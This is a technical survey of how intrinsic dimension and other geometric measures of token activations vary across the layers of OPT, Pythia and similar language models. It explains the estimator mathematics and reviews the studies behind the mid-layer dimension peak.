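# How the Geometry of Token Activations Changes Across the Layers of Language Models such as OPT and Pythia

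## Activations, layers and the models measured

A transformer language model splits a text into short pieces and represents each piece as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It updates these vectors at every layer and uses the last layer's output to predict the next piece. The vectors from many pieces or many texts form a cloud of points whose shape changes from layer to layer. Researchers measure that shape in several ways and plot each measure against layer number to get a layer profile. Some researchers think the peaks and dips in these profiles show where in the network a model does different kinds of work. Others argue that some of the peaks and dips come from the sample or the measuring method. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from two families of open models, OPT and Pythia. Meta AI released OPT in 2022, and the research group EleutherAI released Pythia in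 2023.

### From text to a prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer, a separate program with a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 entries, splits the text into tokens before the model runs. OPT uses the tokenizer from OpenAI's GPT-2, while Pythia uses one that EleutherAI fitted to its own training corpus, so the same sentence can produce a different number of tokens in the two families.

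The embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the row for each token. At this point the word "bank" has the same row in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. Context enters afterwards, through two kinds of block. An attention block lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, never from those after it. A feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and this running sum is the residual stream, a term for which later papers cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. One attention block and one feed-forward block make up a layer, so the update at layer $\ell$, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it,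 is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

After layer $\ell$, a model represents each token as a vector $h_\ell$, called the token's hidden state or activation. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

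### Layer 0 and the last layer

Most of the profiles discussed here are computed from `hidden_states`, a list returned by Hugging Face's Transformers library. For a model with 32 layers, the list has 33 entries, because entry 0 is the output of the embedding layer, before any attention or feed-forward block has acted.

Hugging Face's *OPT* documentation describes the list of hidden states as the embedding output plus the output of each layer, but Hugging Face's code for OPT applies the model's final normalisation before storing the last entry. In a 32-layer model, entries 1 to 31 therefore hold the raw residual stream, entry 32 holds a normalised version, and the raw output of layer 32 is missing from the list.

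Layer normalisation takes a vector $u$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then stretches and shifts the result with learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \gamma \odot \frac{u - \mu(u)}{\sigma(u)} + \beta.$$

The division in layer normalisation discards each vector's length. If one token's vector is three times another's, the two are far apart in the residual stream but coincide after normalisation. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, every vector has length 64 (the square root of 4,096) after the division, so the vectors all lie on a sphere. The learned stretch and shift then turn this sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) states in a lemma. Normalisation also affects measures based on angles, because the stretch differs from coordinate to coordinate and the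 shift moves all the vectors in the same direction.

Subtracting the mean seems to matter much less. It removes the part of a vector along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found no large component along that direction in the hidden vectors of the models it examined, including Pythia-6.9B.

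Normalisation strongly affects the final point of a profile because it removes length that the vectors have gained over the preceding layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites observations that the length of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in several models. For *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained probes (small readers fitted to hidden states) to recover the grammatical links between words, once from raw residual vectors and once from layer-normalised copies. The best score was 0.7755 with raw vectors and 0.7741 with normalised ones. The gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest layers, where the raw vectors grow sharply. The experiment concerns grammar rather than the shape of a cloud, but it suggests that the choice between raw and normalised vectors matters most where the library switches from one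 to the other.

A change between the last two points of a profile therefore combines the effects of the last layer and the normalisation, and a researcher cannot separate them using the stored list alone. To make the final point comparable with the earlier ones, the researcher has to capture the last layer's output before the normalisation or normalise the output of every layer.

### OPT and Pythia

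OPT stands for Open Pre-trained Transformers. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to match the sizes and performance of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose weights outsiders could not inspect. They released the models with up to 66 billion parameters openly and offered the 175-billion-parameter model to researchers on request. The training text comes from existing collections: books, stories and news from the corpus used to train the earlier model RoBERTa, parts of the Pile (a large English collection that EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources), and Reddit conversations.

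In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced a suite for studying how language models develop during training and how they change with size. They trained models of eight sizes on the Pile and the same eight sizes on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates, 16 models in all. Within each dataset, they used the same data order for every size. For each model they published 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. They counted two checkpoints for OPT.

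| OPT | Pythia | Layers | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 70M | 6 | 512 |
| 125M | 160M | 12 | 768 |
| 350M | 410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| – | 1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| 1.3B | 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| 2.7B | 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.7B | 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 |
| 13B | 12B | 40 (OPT), 36 (Pythia) | 5,120 |
| 30B | – | 48 | 7,168 |
| 66B | – | 64 | 9,216 |
| 175B | – | 96 | 12,288 |

Larger models do not always have more layers. Pythia-1B, for example, has fewer than Pythia-410M. This is one reason many profiles use relative depth (layer number divided by the number of layers) on the horizontal axis.

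OPT and Pythia are far less capable than current models, but researchers still measure them because they provide access to every hidden state, which a layer profile requires. Companies that sell access to a model's answers do not normally provide this. Researchers can also compare Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same data, and use its checkpoints to see when in training a profile takes its final form. Older profiles of both families also make it easier to judge a new measure.

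The newer models measured alongside OPT and Pythia are mostly of similar size. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B together with Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B. All five have 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, so their profiles are easy to compare layer by layer. Of the three newer models, only OLMo has public training data. More recent work on hidden states covers larger and later models. For example, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, in Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in reasoning models that DeepSeek derived from them.

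### Design differences that could affect geometry

OPT has a learned vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's embedding before the library stores layer 0. Pythia adds no position vector to the residual stream. It uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate part of each query and key vector inside every attention block by an angle that depends on the token's position. Two occurrences of "the" are therefore the same point at layer 0 of Pythia but different points at layer 0 of OPT. Any measure based on the distance to a point's nearest neighbours has to account for such duplicates.

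The blocks also connect differently. In OPT the attention block adds its output first, and the feed-forward block reads the updated stream. In Pythia both blocks read the stream as it stood at the start of the layer, and the model adds the two outputs together:

$$\text{OPT:}\quad a = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(h)),\qquad h' = a + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}_2(a))$$

$$\text{Pythia:}\quad h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(h)) + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}_2(h))$$

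Each OPT layer runs attention and then the MLP, while each Pythia layer runs them in parallel. Llama-3, Mistral and OLMo also run them in sequence, but use rotary position embeddings as Pythia does.

OPT uses the same table of token vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, while Pythia uses a separate table for each. The second table adds parameters, which is why Pythia-160M has a larger number in its name than OPT-125M, even though the two models have the same depth and vector length.

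OPT and Pythia also differ in how a prompt begins. According to Hugging Face's documentation, OPT's tokenizer puts a special marker before every prompt, the same one that signals the end of a text. Pythia uses the architecture and tokenizer covered on Hugging Face's *GPT-NeoX* page, and according to that page the tokenizer adds no start marker by default. With default settings, the first point therefore comes from the same token in every OPT prompt, but from whatever word the text begins with in a Pythia prompt. This matters because massive activations, extremely large values that can dominate a measurement of the whole cloud, usually occur at the first position.

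OPT-350M normalises the residual stream after each block has added its output, whereas the other OPT models normalise only the copy that each block reads. Its vectors therefore cannot keep growing with depth, and every layer from 1 onward is normalised, while in the other models only the last entry is. It has no final normalisation after the last block. Its word vectors also have fewer than the 1,024 coordinates used in its layers, so one matrix expands them before the first layer and another shrinks the output after the last. The library applies the shrinking matrix before it stores the final entry, so the last point of an OPT-350M profile describes vectors in a smaller space than the earlier points do. Biderman and colleagues list the model as equivalent to Pythia-410M, which is fair for depth and vector size, but the two models normalise differently, and this affects any comparison of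 their profiles.

OPT and Pythia differ in all these respects and in their training text, so a difference between their profiles is not enough to identify a single cause.

### Two ways to form a cloud

A dataset-level cloud takes one vector from each text, usually the hidden state of the last token. For example, the texts "The cat sat on the mat", "Rain fell all night" and "She sold the house" contribute three points at every layer, for "mat", "night" and "house". A prompt-level cloud takes the vectors of all the tokens in a single text. If each word is one token, "The cat sat on the mat" gives a cloud of six points, or seven in OPT, which adds a start marker. The other two texts each give a separate cloud.

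Cheng and colleagues used dataset-level clouds. From each of three corpora they drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks and split them into five groups of 10,000. Each sequence contributed the vector of its last token, so each cloud had 10,000 points. They chose the last token because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no other token's vector can contain information about the whole sequence. At layer 0, before attention has acted, even the last token's vector has no information about the words before it, and the cloud reflects little more than which tokens the sequences end on.

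Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, studied prompt-level clouds using 2,244 documents from the Pile, each cut to its first 1,024 tokens. Each document gave a cloud of 1,024 points at every layer and a profile across the layers, and they averaged the profiles. They report that intrinsic dimension is typically around 10 for a prompt-level cloud and around 40 for a dataset-level one. They attribute the gap to content, because the tokens of one document share a subject while the last tokens of thousands of unrelated texts do not. A figure for one kind of cloud therefore can't be used to check a figure for the other, even in the same model at the same layer.

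Four measures are common in this literature. Intrinsic dimension (ID) is the number of independent directions needed to describe the cloud of vectors near a point, usually far fewer than the number of components in each vector. Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly the vectors' total squared length is spread across the cloud's principal directions. Anisotropy is the degree to which the vectors point in similar directions or share one dominant direction. Path curvature is the average angle by which the path through successive tokens' hidden states turns at each step. It depends on token order, so it applies only to the hidden states of a single text.

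## Estimating intrinsic dimension, with three sizes of OPT as the example

A loosely rolled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers locate any point on it: the distance along the sheet and the distance across it. Its intrinsic dimension (ID) is therefore 2. Similarly, each hidden state in OPT-6.7B is a vector with 4,096 coordinates, but a cloud of these vectors may have a far lower ID.

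Principal component analysis (PCA), the most familiar way to count dimensions, gives 3 for the roll. PCA finds the straight direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The estimate is the number of directions whose variance exceeds some threshold. No flat plane contains the roll, so two directions are not enough. The overcount can be much larger. A thin curve that bends through 100 coordinates has an ID of 1, yet PCA may count 100 directions. Applying PCA to small regions, where the sheet is nearly flat, reduces the problem. But as Levina and Bickel point out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, the answer then depends heavily on the choice of regions and threshold.

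A PCA count is still useful for other purposes. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, distinguish the global dimensionality of a cloud, roughly the number of straight directions it spans as a whole, from its local dimension. Global dimensionality matters when separating two groups of points with a flat boundary, as a linear probe does. A strongly curved cloud can have a high global dimensionality and a low ID.

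### From two distances to a dimension

Nearest-neighbour methods estimate dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4, the volume of a ball by 8, and volume in $d$ dimensions by $2^d$. If the points have an even density, the number of neighbours within that radius grows by the same factor.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced this idea to two distances per point. Their estimator is called TwoNN, for two nearest neighbours. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let $\omega_d$ be the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. The ball that reaches to the first neighbour, and the shell between the first neighbour and the second, have volumes

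$$v_1 = \omega_d\, r_1^d, \qquad v_2 = \omega_d\,(r_2^d - r_1^d).$$

If the density around the point is constant, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution, and their mean is 1 divided by the density. Both tend to be small in a crowded region and large in a sparse one. Dividing one by the other cancels the density, and the ratio exceeds any value $R$ with probability $1/(1+R)$. Writing $\mu = r_2/r_1$, the ratio of volumes equals $\mu^d - 1$, and substituting this gives

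$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}.$$

The formula depends only on the dimension. In two dimensions, one point in four has a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as its nearest. In 20 dimensions, about one point in a million does.

It follows that the natural logarithm of $\mu$ averages $1/d$. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable, is therefore the inverse of the average log ratio over all $N$ points:

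$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln (r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

Suppose that 10,000 last-token vectors give log ratios that add up to 500. The mean is 0.05, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.05 = 20. A log ratio of 0.05 means that the second neighbour is only about 5% farther away than the first. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) uses $N-1$ instead of $N$ to remove a small bias, which changes the estimate to 19.998. The standard error would be about 0.2 if the ratios were independent, but they are not fully independent because nearby points share neighbours. The formula fails when two points coincide, because $r_1$ is then zero, so a researcher has to remove duplicates first.

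Facco and colleagues originally estimated $d$ by fitting a straight line. They plotted $-\ln(1-F(\mu))$ against $\ln \mu$, where $F(\mu)$ is the fraction of ratios up to $\mu$, fitted a line through the origin, and took its slope as $d$. On 2,500 points from a rolled sheet, this gave 2.01. On a 20-dimensional cloud with some very isolated points, it gave 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%, which they then left out as a rule. Two implementations of TwoNN can therefore give different estimates for the same cloud if only one discards these ratios.

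### Using more distant neighbours

Levina and Bickel had earlier used all of a point's first $k$ neighbours. For one point, with $r_j$ the distance to the $j$-th neighbour, their estimate is

$$\hat d_k = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

They averaged this over all points, and then over every $k$ from 10 to 20. On rolled sheets of 1,000 points, whose true dimension is 2, they got 2.1 on average. Part of the excess arises because inverting each point's average log ratio before taking the mean inflates the result by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$, or 12.5% at $k = 10$. The physicist David MacKay and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani proposed averaging the log ratios over all points and then inverting once. For example, if two points have log ratios of 0.04 and 0.06, their separate estimates are 25 and 16.7, with a mean of 20.8, whereas inverting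 the mean log ratio of 0.05 gives 20. With $k = 2$, the corrected version is the TwoNN formula.

GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, again uses two distances per point, but to neighbours farther away. In the usual version these are neighbours $k$ and $2k$, so "$k = 32$" refers to the 32nd and 64th neighbours. Under locally even density, the ratio $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$ has the distribution

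$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(k,k)}\;\mu^{-kd-1}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{k-1}, \qquad \mu > 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a constant once $k$ is fixed. At $k = 1$ the formula reduces to TwoNN. For larger $k$ no formula gives the best $d$ directly, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most likely. Denti and colleagues show that the likelihood has a single peak, which makes the search easy.

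A simple argument gives the size of the ratio. The ball that reaches to neighbour 64 holds about twice as many points as the ball that reaches to neighbour 32, so it has about twice the volume, and its radius is larger by a factor of about $2^{1/d}$. The exact result comes from a proof by Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*: the log ratio is a sum of independent exponential variables with rates $kd, (k+1)d, \ldots, (2k-1)d$. Its mean is therefore

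$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{2k-1}\right),$$

which at $k = 32$ is about $0.701/d$.

| Dimension | Typical ratio of 64th to 32nd neighbour distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 1.073 |
| 20 | 1.036 |
| 40 | 1.018 |

An ID of 10 and an ID of 20 thus differ by less than four percentage points in relative distance. Anything that slightly compresses or stretches the distances in a neighbourhood can shift the estimate by several dimensions.

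Random scatter is less of a problem than one would expect from these small numbers. The standard deviation of one point's log ratio is as large as its mean with TwoNN, but only about 18% of the mean with GRIDE at $k = 32$. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots the distribution of the ratio for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the curves overlap heavily at $k = 1$ but much less at $k = 16$ and $k = 256$. Systematic errors are harder to remove because they affect all the points together and so do not average out.

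### Noise, curvature and the search for a plateau

The main systematic errors depend on scale, that is, on the size of the neighbourhood. Real data rarely lie exactly on a smooth surface. If small random errors push the points of a sheet slightly off it in all directions, then at distances smaller than the errors the cloud has no visible sheet, and the estimate is too high. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral, a curve of dimension 1, and added noise in all three coordinates. Their estimates were:

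| Neighbours compared | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 2.99 |
| 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

TwoNN estimates the dimension of the noise, with a narrow confidence interval of 2.91 to 3.08, so a narrow interval does not show that the scale is right.

The final estimate matches the true dimension, but if we didn't know the true dimension, an estimate at one scale would not be convincing. Very large neighbourhoods lower the estimate whatever the data. In another experiment, Denti and colleagues placed 10,000 points evenly in cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions. As the neighbourhoods grew to include most of the points, the estimates for all the cubes fell towards 1. This happens partly because a large ball around a point extends past the cube's boundary into empty space. Curvature and uneven density also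 affect estimates at large scales. On a rolled sheet, a large enough ball reaches the next turn of the roll and picks up points that are near in a straight line but far away along the sheet. Where the density varies, a neighbourhood with twice as many points does not necessarily have twice the volume.

The standard remedy is to vary the scale and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate hardly changes. Facco and colleagues did this with TwoNN by discarding points, which leaves the remaining points with more distant neighbours. They took 50,000 points on a plane and added noise in 20 further directions. With subsamples of about 1,000 points the estimate levelled off at 2, and with more points it rose as the noise began to affect it. But small subsamples give uncertain estimates. When Denti and colleagues kept only 0.1% of the points on the spiral, which left five, the confidence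 interval ran from 0.69 to 4.37. GRIDE increases the scale by raising $k$ instead, so it keeps every point.

An experiment also supports the choice of $2k$ for the farther neighbour. In the 2021 preprint, Denti and colleagues compared neighbours whose ranks differed by factors of 2, 20 and 50 on a noisy two-dimensional cloud. The estimate came down to 2.1 at an average neighbour distance of 0.08 with a factor of 2, 0.14 with a factor of 20, and 0.18 with a factor of 50. The plateau was therefore broader and easier to find with a factor of 2.

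Even an estimate that plateaus can be wrong in high dimensions. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a 20-dimensional ball, the central point's nearest neighbour lies about 63% of the way to the edge, and its 32nd neighbour about 75% of the way. In a disc with the same number of points, the 32nd neighbour lies only about 6% of the way out. A neighbourhood that contains a tiny share of the sample can thus extend across most of the cloud. Halving the neighbour distances in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points, so more data helps very slowly. For this reason, Denti and colleagues advise treating high estimates as lower bounds, and Levina and Bickel describe underestimation in high dimensions as a problem for all the methods. An ID of 20 for a layer may be too low because the sample is small or too high because of noise.

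### ID and compression in OPT-350M, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, made the first broad comparison of ID estimators on language-model activations, using three sizes of OPT. Their texts included books, Wikipedia, news, tweets, film reviews, computer code and sentences from standard language-understanding tests. They also sampled a corpus from each model. For each dataset, they formed a dataset-level cloud of up to 50,000 points.

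Three of the 12 estimators tried, all nearest-neighbour methods, gave no sensible results. One returned 10 for almost every layer of every dataset, and the other two returned values close to the number of coordinates in the vectors. The remaining nine were PCA, TwoNN, a version of the Levina–Bickel estimator, four other nearest-neighbour methods, correlation dimension, and Fisher separability. Correlation dimension measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with radius. Fisher separability measures how easily a flat boundary can separate one point from the rest.

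They chose expected simplex skewness (ESS) for their main results because it was the only method whose results correlated significantly with those of all the others. ESS takes ten neighbours of each point and draws lines to them from their common centre. These lines tend to be nearly perpendicular to each other in a high-dimensional neighbourhood, but they cannot all be nearly perpendicular in a low-dimensional one. ESS compares the volumes of the shapes the lines form with the volumes they would form if they were perpendicular, and finds the dimension that fits best.

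With ESS, the highest ID across the layers was below 100 for all but a few datasets, and typical values were in the tens. ID stayed in roughly the same range even though the vector length doubles from OPT-350M to OPT-1.3B and again to OPT-6.7B. For a given dataset, the three models' layer profiles also had similar shapes, with slightly higher values in the larger models. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni take this as evidence that models trained on the same data recover the same underlying structure. The result makes it unlikely that ID simply reflects the number of coordinates, but it is weaker evidence about the true dimension of language, since the same sample sizes and estimator would produce similar underestimates in all three models.

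The study's main question was whether ID is related to information-theoretic compression. A model that gives probability $p$ to the next token can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the token's surprisal. A token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so an average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8. A model with lower perplexity predicts the text better and can store it in less space.

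Datasets with higher perplexity tended to have higher maximum ID. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.66 for OPT-350M, 0.49 for OPT-1.3B and 0.51 for OPT-6.7B. ID also predicted how well a model adapted to a dataset with further training. For OPT-6.7B, the correlation between ID before this training and perplexity after it was 0.73.

To find out which features of text affect ID, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni altered Wikipedia text in three ways. They shuffled the tokens within each sequence, replaced each vocabulary item consistently with another, or replaced every token at random. Shuffling raised the maximum ID a little, and both kinds of replacement raised it more. Perplexity also rose. They conclude that familiar words and grammar allow a model to represent text in fewer dimensions, and that the words account for most of the effect.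 However, the five-model study of 2024 found lower ID for shuffled text in the middle layers, so the increase from shuffling does not hold for every layer and shuffling method.

The correlations are moderate, and the altered texts may account for part of them because they score high on both measures. Vocabulary size also correlated with maximum ID, at 0.50 for OPT-6.7B, although it had no positive correlation with perplexity. A high ID can therefore reflect a large vocabulary as well as text that the model predicts poorly.

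### Different layer profiles from the same activations

The choice of estimator can change the shape of a layer profile. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni applied their nine working methods to the same OPT-6.7B activations for a dataset of tweets, and the results differed both in the size of the dimension and in how it changes from layer to layer. Because the activations were identical, these differences can only come from the methods and their settings.

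We should expect some disagreement between the methods. PCA counts straight directions across the whole cloud, so if the cloud bends at one layer, the count can rise even though the local dimension stays the same. Fisher separability underestimates the dimension when points are unevenly distributed, as transformer activations often are. The nearest-neighbour methods also used different numbers of neighbours. TwoNN used two, ESS used ten, and two other methods used 20 and 100. The comparison did not vary the method and the number of neighbours separately, so a difference between two of these methods' profiles could come from either or both.

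Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni favour the nearest-neighbour methods because these best predicted perplexity and ease of further training, and they add that no single estimator can be said to give the true ID. This is a reasonable way to choose a useful statistic, but it does not validate the shape of an ID profile across layers. The correlations mostly used one number per dataset, such as the maximum over all layers, so a method could rank datasets well and still place the peak at the wrong layer.

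With ESS, most of the OPT-6.7B profiles were nearly flat. For a few datasets, the estimates rose in the early layers and again in the middle. For text sampled from the model, they rose gradually and then fell suddenly in the late layers. As the sample size increased, the estimates levelled off at around 10,000 points, but this check covered only one corpus and the last layer. GRIDE was not among the 12 methods, but the appendix lists it as one to try next.

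Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE for the five-model study. Two of them, Diego Doimo and Alessandro Laio, had helped develop the estimator. For each model and corpus, they computed the ID at $k = 2, 4, 8$ and so on, plotted the results for several layers, and chose a $k$ on the plateau by eye. For OPT-6.7B they chose 16 for books and Wikipedia (neighbours 16 and 32) and 32 for the Pile (neighbours 32 and 64). For Pythia-6.9B they chose 32 for all three corpora. Halving or doubling $k$ barely changed the ID values and did not change the shapes of the profiles.

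At these settings, OPT-6.7B has a clear peak at about layers 17 to 23, whereas the earlier study found mostly flat profiles for the same model. The change of estimator and scale may explain the difference, but the studies also differed in other ways. The later study used sequences of 20 words, while the earlier one used texts of varying length. The earlier study also describes taking its vectors after layer normalisation, whereas the later one used the library's stored hidden states, which for most layers of OPT-6.7B are not normalised. The scale analysis answers the objection that the peak depends on one arbitrary value of $k$, but all its curves come from GRIDE, so it does not show that a different kind of estimator would find the same peak. Using one $k$ for all layers also assumes that a scale suitable for one layer suits the others.

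Later studies still use GRIDE but choose $k$ by different rules. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) selects a value on a plateau for each model and training checkpoint. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) selects the $k$ at which the mean ID across layers stabilises at its maximum, which favours higher estimates when there is more than one plateau. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) replaces the single $k$ with a separate neighbourhood for each point, as large as possible while the density inside it stays roughly constant. This avoids choosing $k$ by eye, but the method still assumes that the whole cloud has one dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) makes the same assumption and leaves for future work a method called Hidalgo, which allows different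 parts of a cloud to have different dimensions.

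## The intrinsic-dimension peak in five models and three corpora

The peak measured with GRIDE in OPT-6.7B comes from a larger experiment, in which Cheng and colleagues applied the same procedure to five models and three collections of text. They wanted to know whether intrinsic dimension (ID) changes with depth in the same way across language models, and whether the pattern depends on the text.

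Most of the earlier evidence concerned other kinds of data, and it shows that an early ID peak also occurs outside language. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) measured ID in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. It used TwoNN and averaged the token vectors of each protein or image instead of taking the last one. In protein models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, ID rose in the first third of the layers to about 20, 25 and 32. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for many layers and rose again at the end. In the image models, ID peaked early at 25 to 32 and dropped to about 22, and in the two larger ones it then formed a second, shallower peak.

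### Models, texts and clouds

OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B have the same depth and vector length, so neither can explain differences between their profiles. The texts come from Bookcorpus (novels), a sample of 10,000 documents from the Pile, and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles).

Cheng and colleagues divided the 50,000 sequences from each corpus into five non-overlapping partitions of 10,000. Each sequence has 20 tokens as the corpus splits text, so a model's tokenizer may produce a few more. A sequence can end mid-sentence. Five models with 33 stored layers each, three corpora and five partitions give 2,475 clouds of 10,000 last-token vectors.

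### The profile from the embedding layer to the output

Layer 0 is a poor baseline for the rest of a profile. "The" is roughly one in twenty words of English text, so around 500 of the 10,000 sequences in a partition should end on it. In Pythia, all of these sequences share a single point at layer 0. The 32nd and 64th neighbours of that point are therefore both at distance zero, and the ratio of their distances is undefined. From layer 1 onward, attention brings in the preceding words and the copies separate.

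In all five models, ID is in the tens, although the activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports a similar range, from 5 to 38, for models with vectors of 768 to 4,096 coordinates. In Pythia, Llama, Mistral and OLMo, a phase of high ID starts at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20, which is from about 0.2 to 0.6 of total depth. In OPT, the phase lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23, or from 0.53 to 0.72 of total depth, so its peak is narrower and begins when the others are nearly over. OPT and Pythia reach the highest ID values of the five.

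In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) locate the ID peak in Pythia-6.9B more exactly, at layer 13. They measured ID with GRIDE on 10,000 contexts of 20 words from the Pile and repeated the measurement on five random samples.

GRIDE uses only ratios of distances, which do not change when all the vectors are multiplied by the same number. The growth of the residual stream with depth therefore cannot produce a peak if it is equal across tokens and directions, although uneven growth could.

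Cheng and colleagues also report a second peak near the end of every model. It is smaller than the first except in OLMo, where the two are equally high. They don't analyse this peak, and it seems less stable than the first. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on 100-word sequences from WikiText, this time with TwoNN. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B again, Pythia-12B, a newer and larger OLMo, and two models from other families, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. All six had a peak in the middle layers, but they report a late one only for OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. The first study had also reported a late peak for Llama and Mistral. The change of estimator or text length may have removed it, or the researchers may have judged a small bump differently.

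### Where a peak starts and ends

Cheng and colleagues define the end of the peak as the first inflection point after the layer with the highest ID, where the curve stops falling faster and begins to level off. To find the start, they move from the maximum towards the input for as long as ID is at least as high as it was at the end of the peak. The earliest layer they reach this way is the start.

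Suppose that ID at layers 7 to 16 is 24, 32, 38, 46, 50, 49, 44, 36, 31 and 29. ID reaches its maximum of 50 at layer 11, then drops by 1, 5, 8, 5 and 2. The drops grow until layer 14 and shrink afterwards, so the peak ends at layer 14, where ID is 36. Before the maximum, ID is above 36 at layers 9 and 10 but only 32 at layer 8, so the peak covers layers 9 to 14.

The rule is easy to apply and leaves little room for choosing convenient edges. But it places the edges partway down the slopes, so a layer just outside the peak can still have a fairly high ID. A small kink in the descent can move the end by several layers, and the start moves with it. The rule also sets no minimum height, so it would mark a span around even a slight bump. When two peaks are about equally high, as in OLMo, a tiny difference determines which one contains the maximum. Baroni and colleagues instead use the nearest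 inflection point on each side, so the spans in the two papers are not strictly comparable.

### New samples, other corpora and longer texts

The profile hardly varies across the five separate partitions of each corpus, so it depends little on which sequences were drawn. In the 2026 repeat, which also used five partitions of 10,000 points, the error bars are almost too small to see. The peak is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the partitions could still share an error. If 10,000 points are too few for an accurate estimate at the peak, all five estimates will be too low by about the same amount.

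Changing the corpus is a harder test because novels, encyclopedia articles and the mixed contents of the Pile differ in vocabulary and style. In each model, the peak appears on all three corpora and starts at nearly the same layer. Its height varies more and is lowest on Bookcorpus in all five models. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because Bookcorpus is the least similar to the models' training data, since it contains only novels and has no capital letters. This explanation fits OPT less well than the other models because OPT's training text included Bookcorpus. The missing capitals or a narrower vocabulary could also lower the peak, and the experiment does not vary these separately. The evidence for the peak's position is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value of ID.

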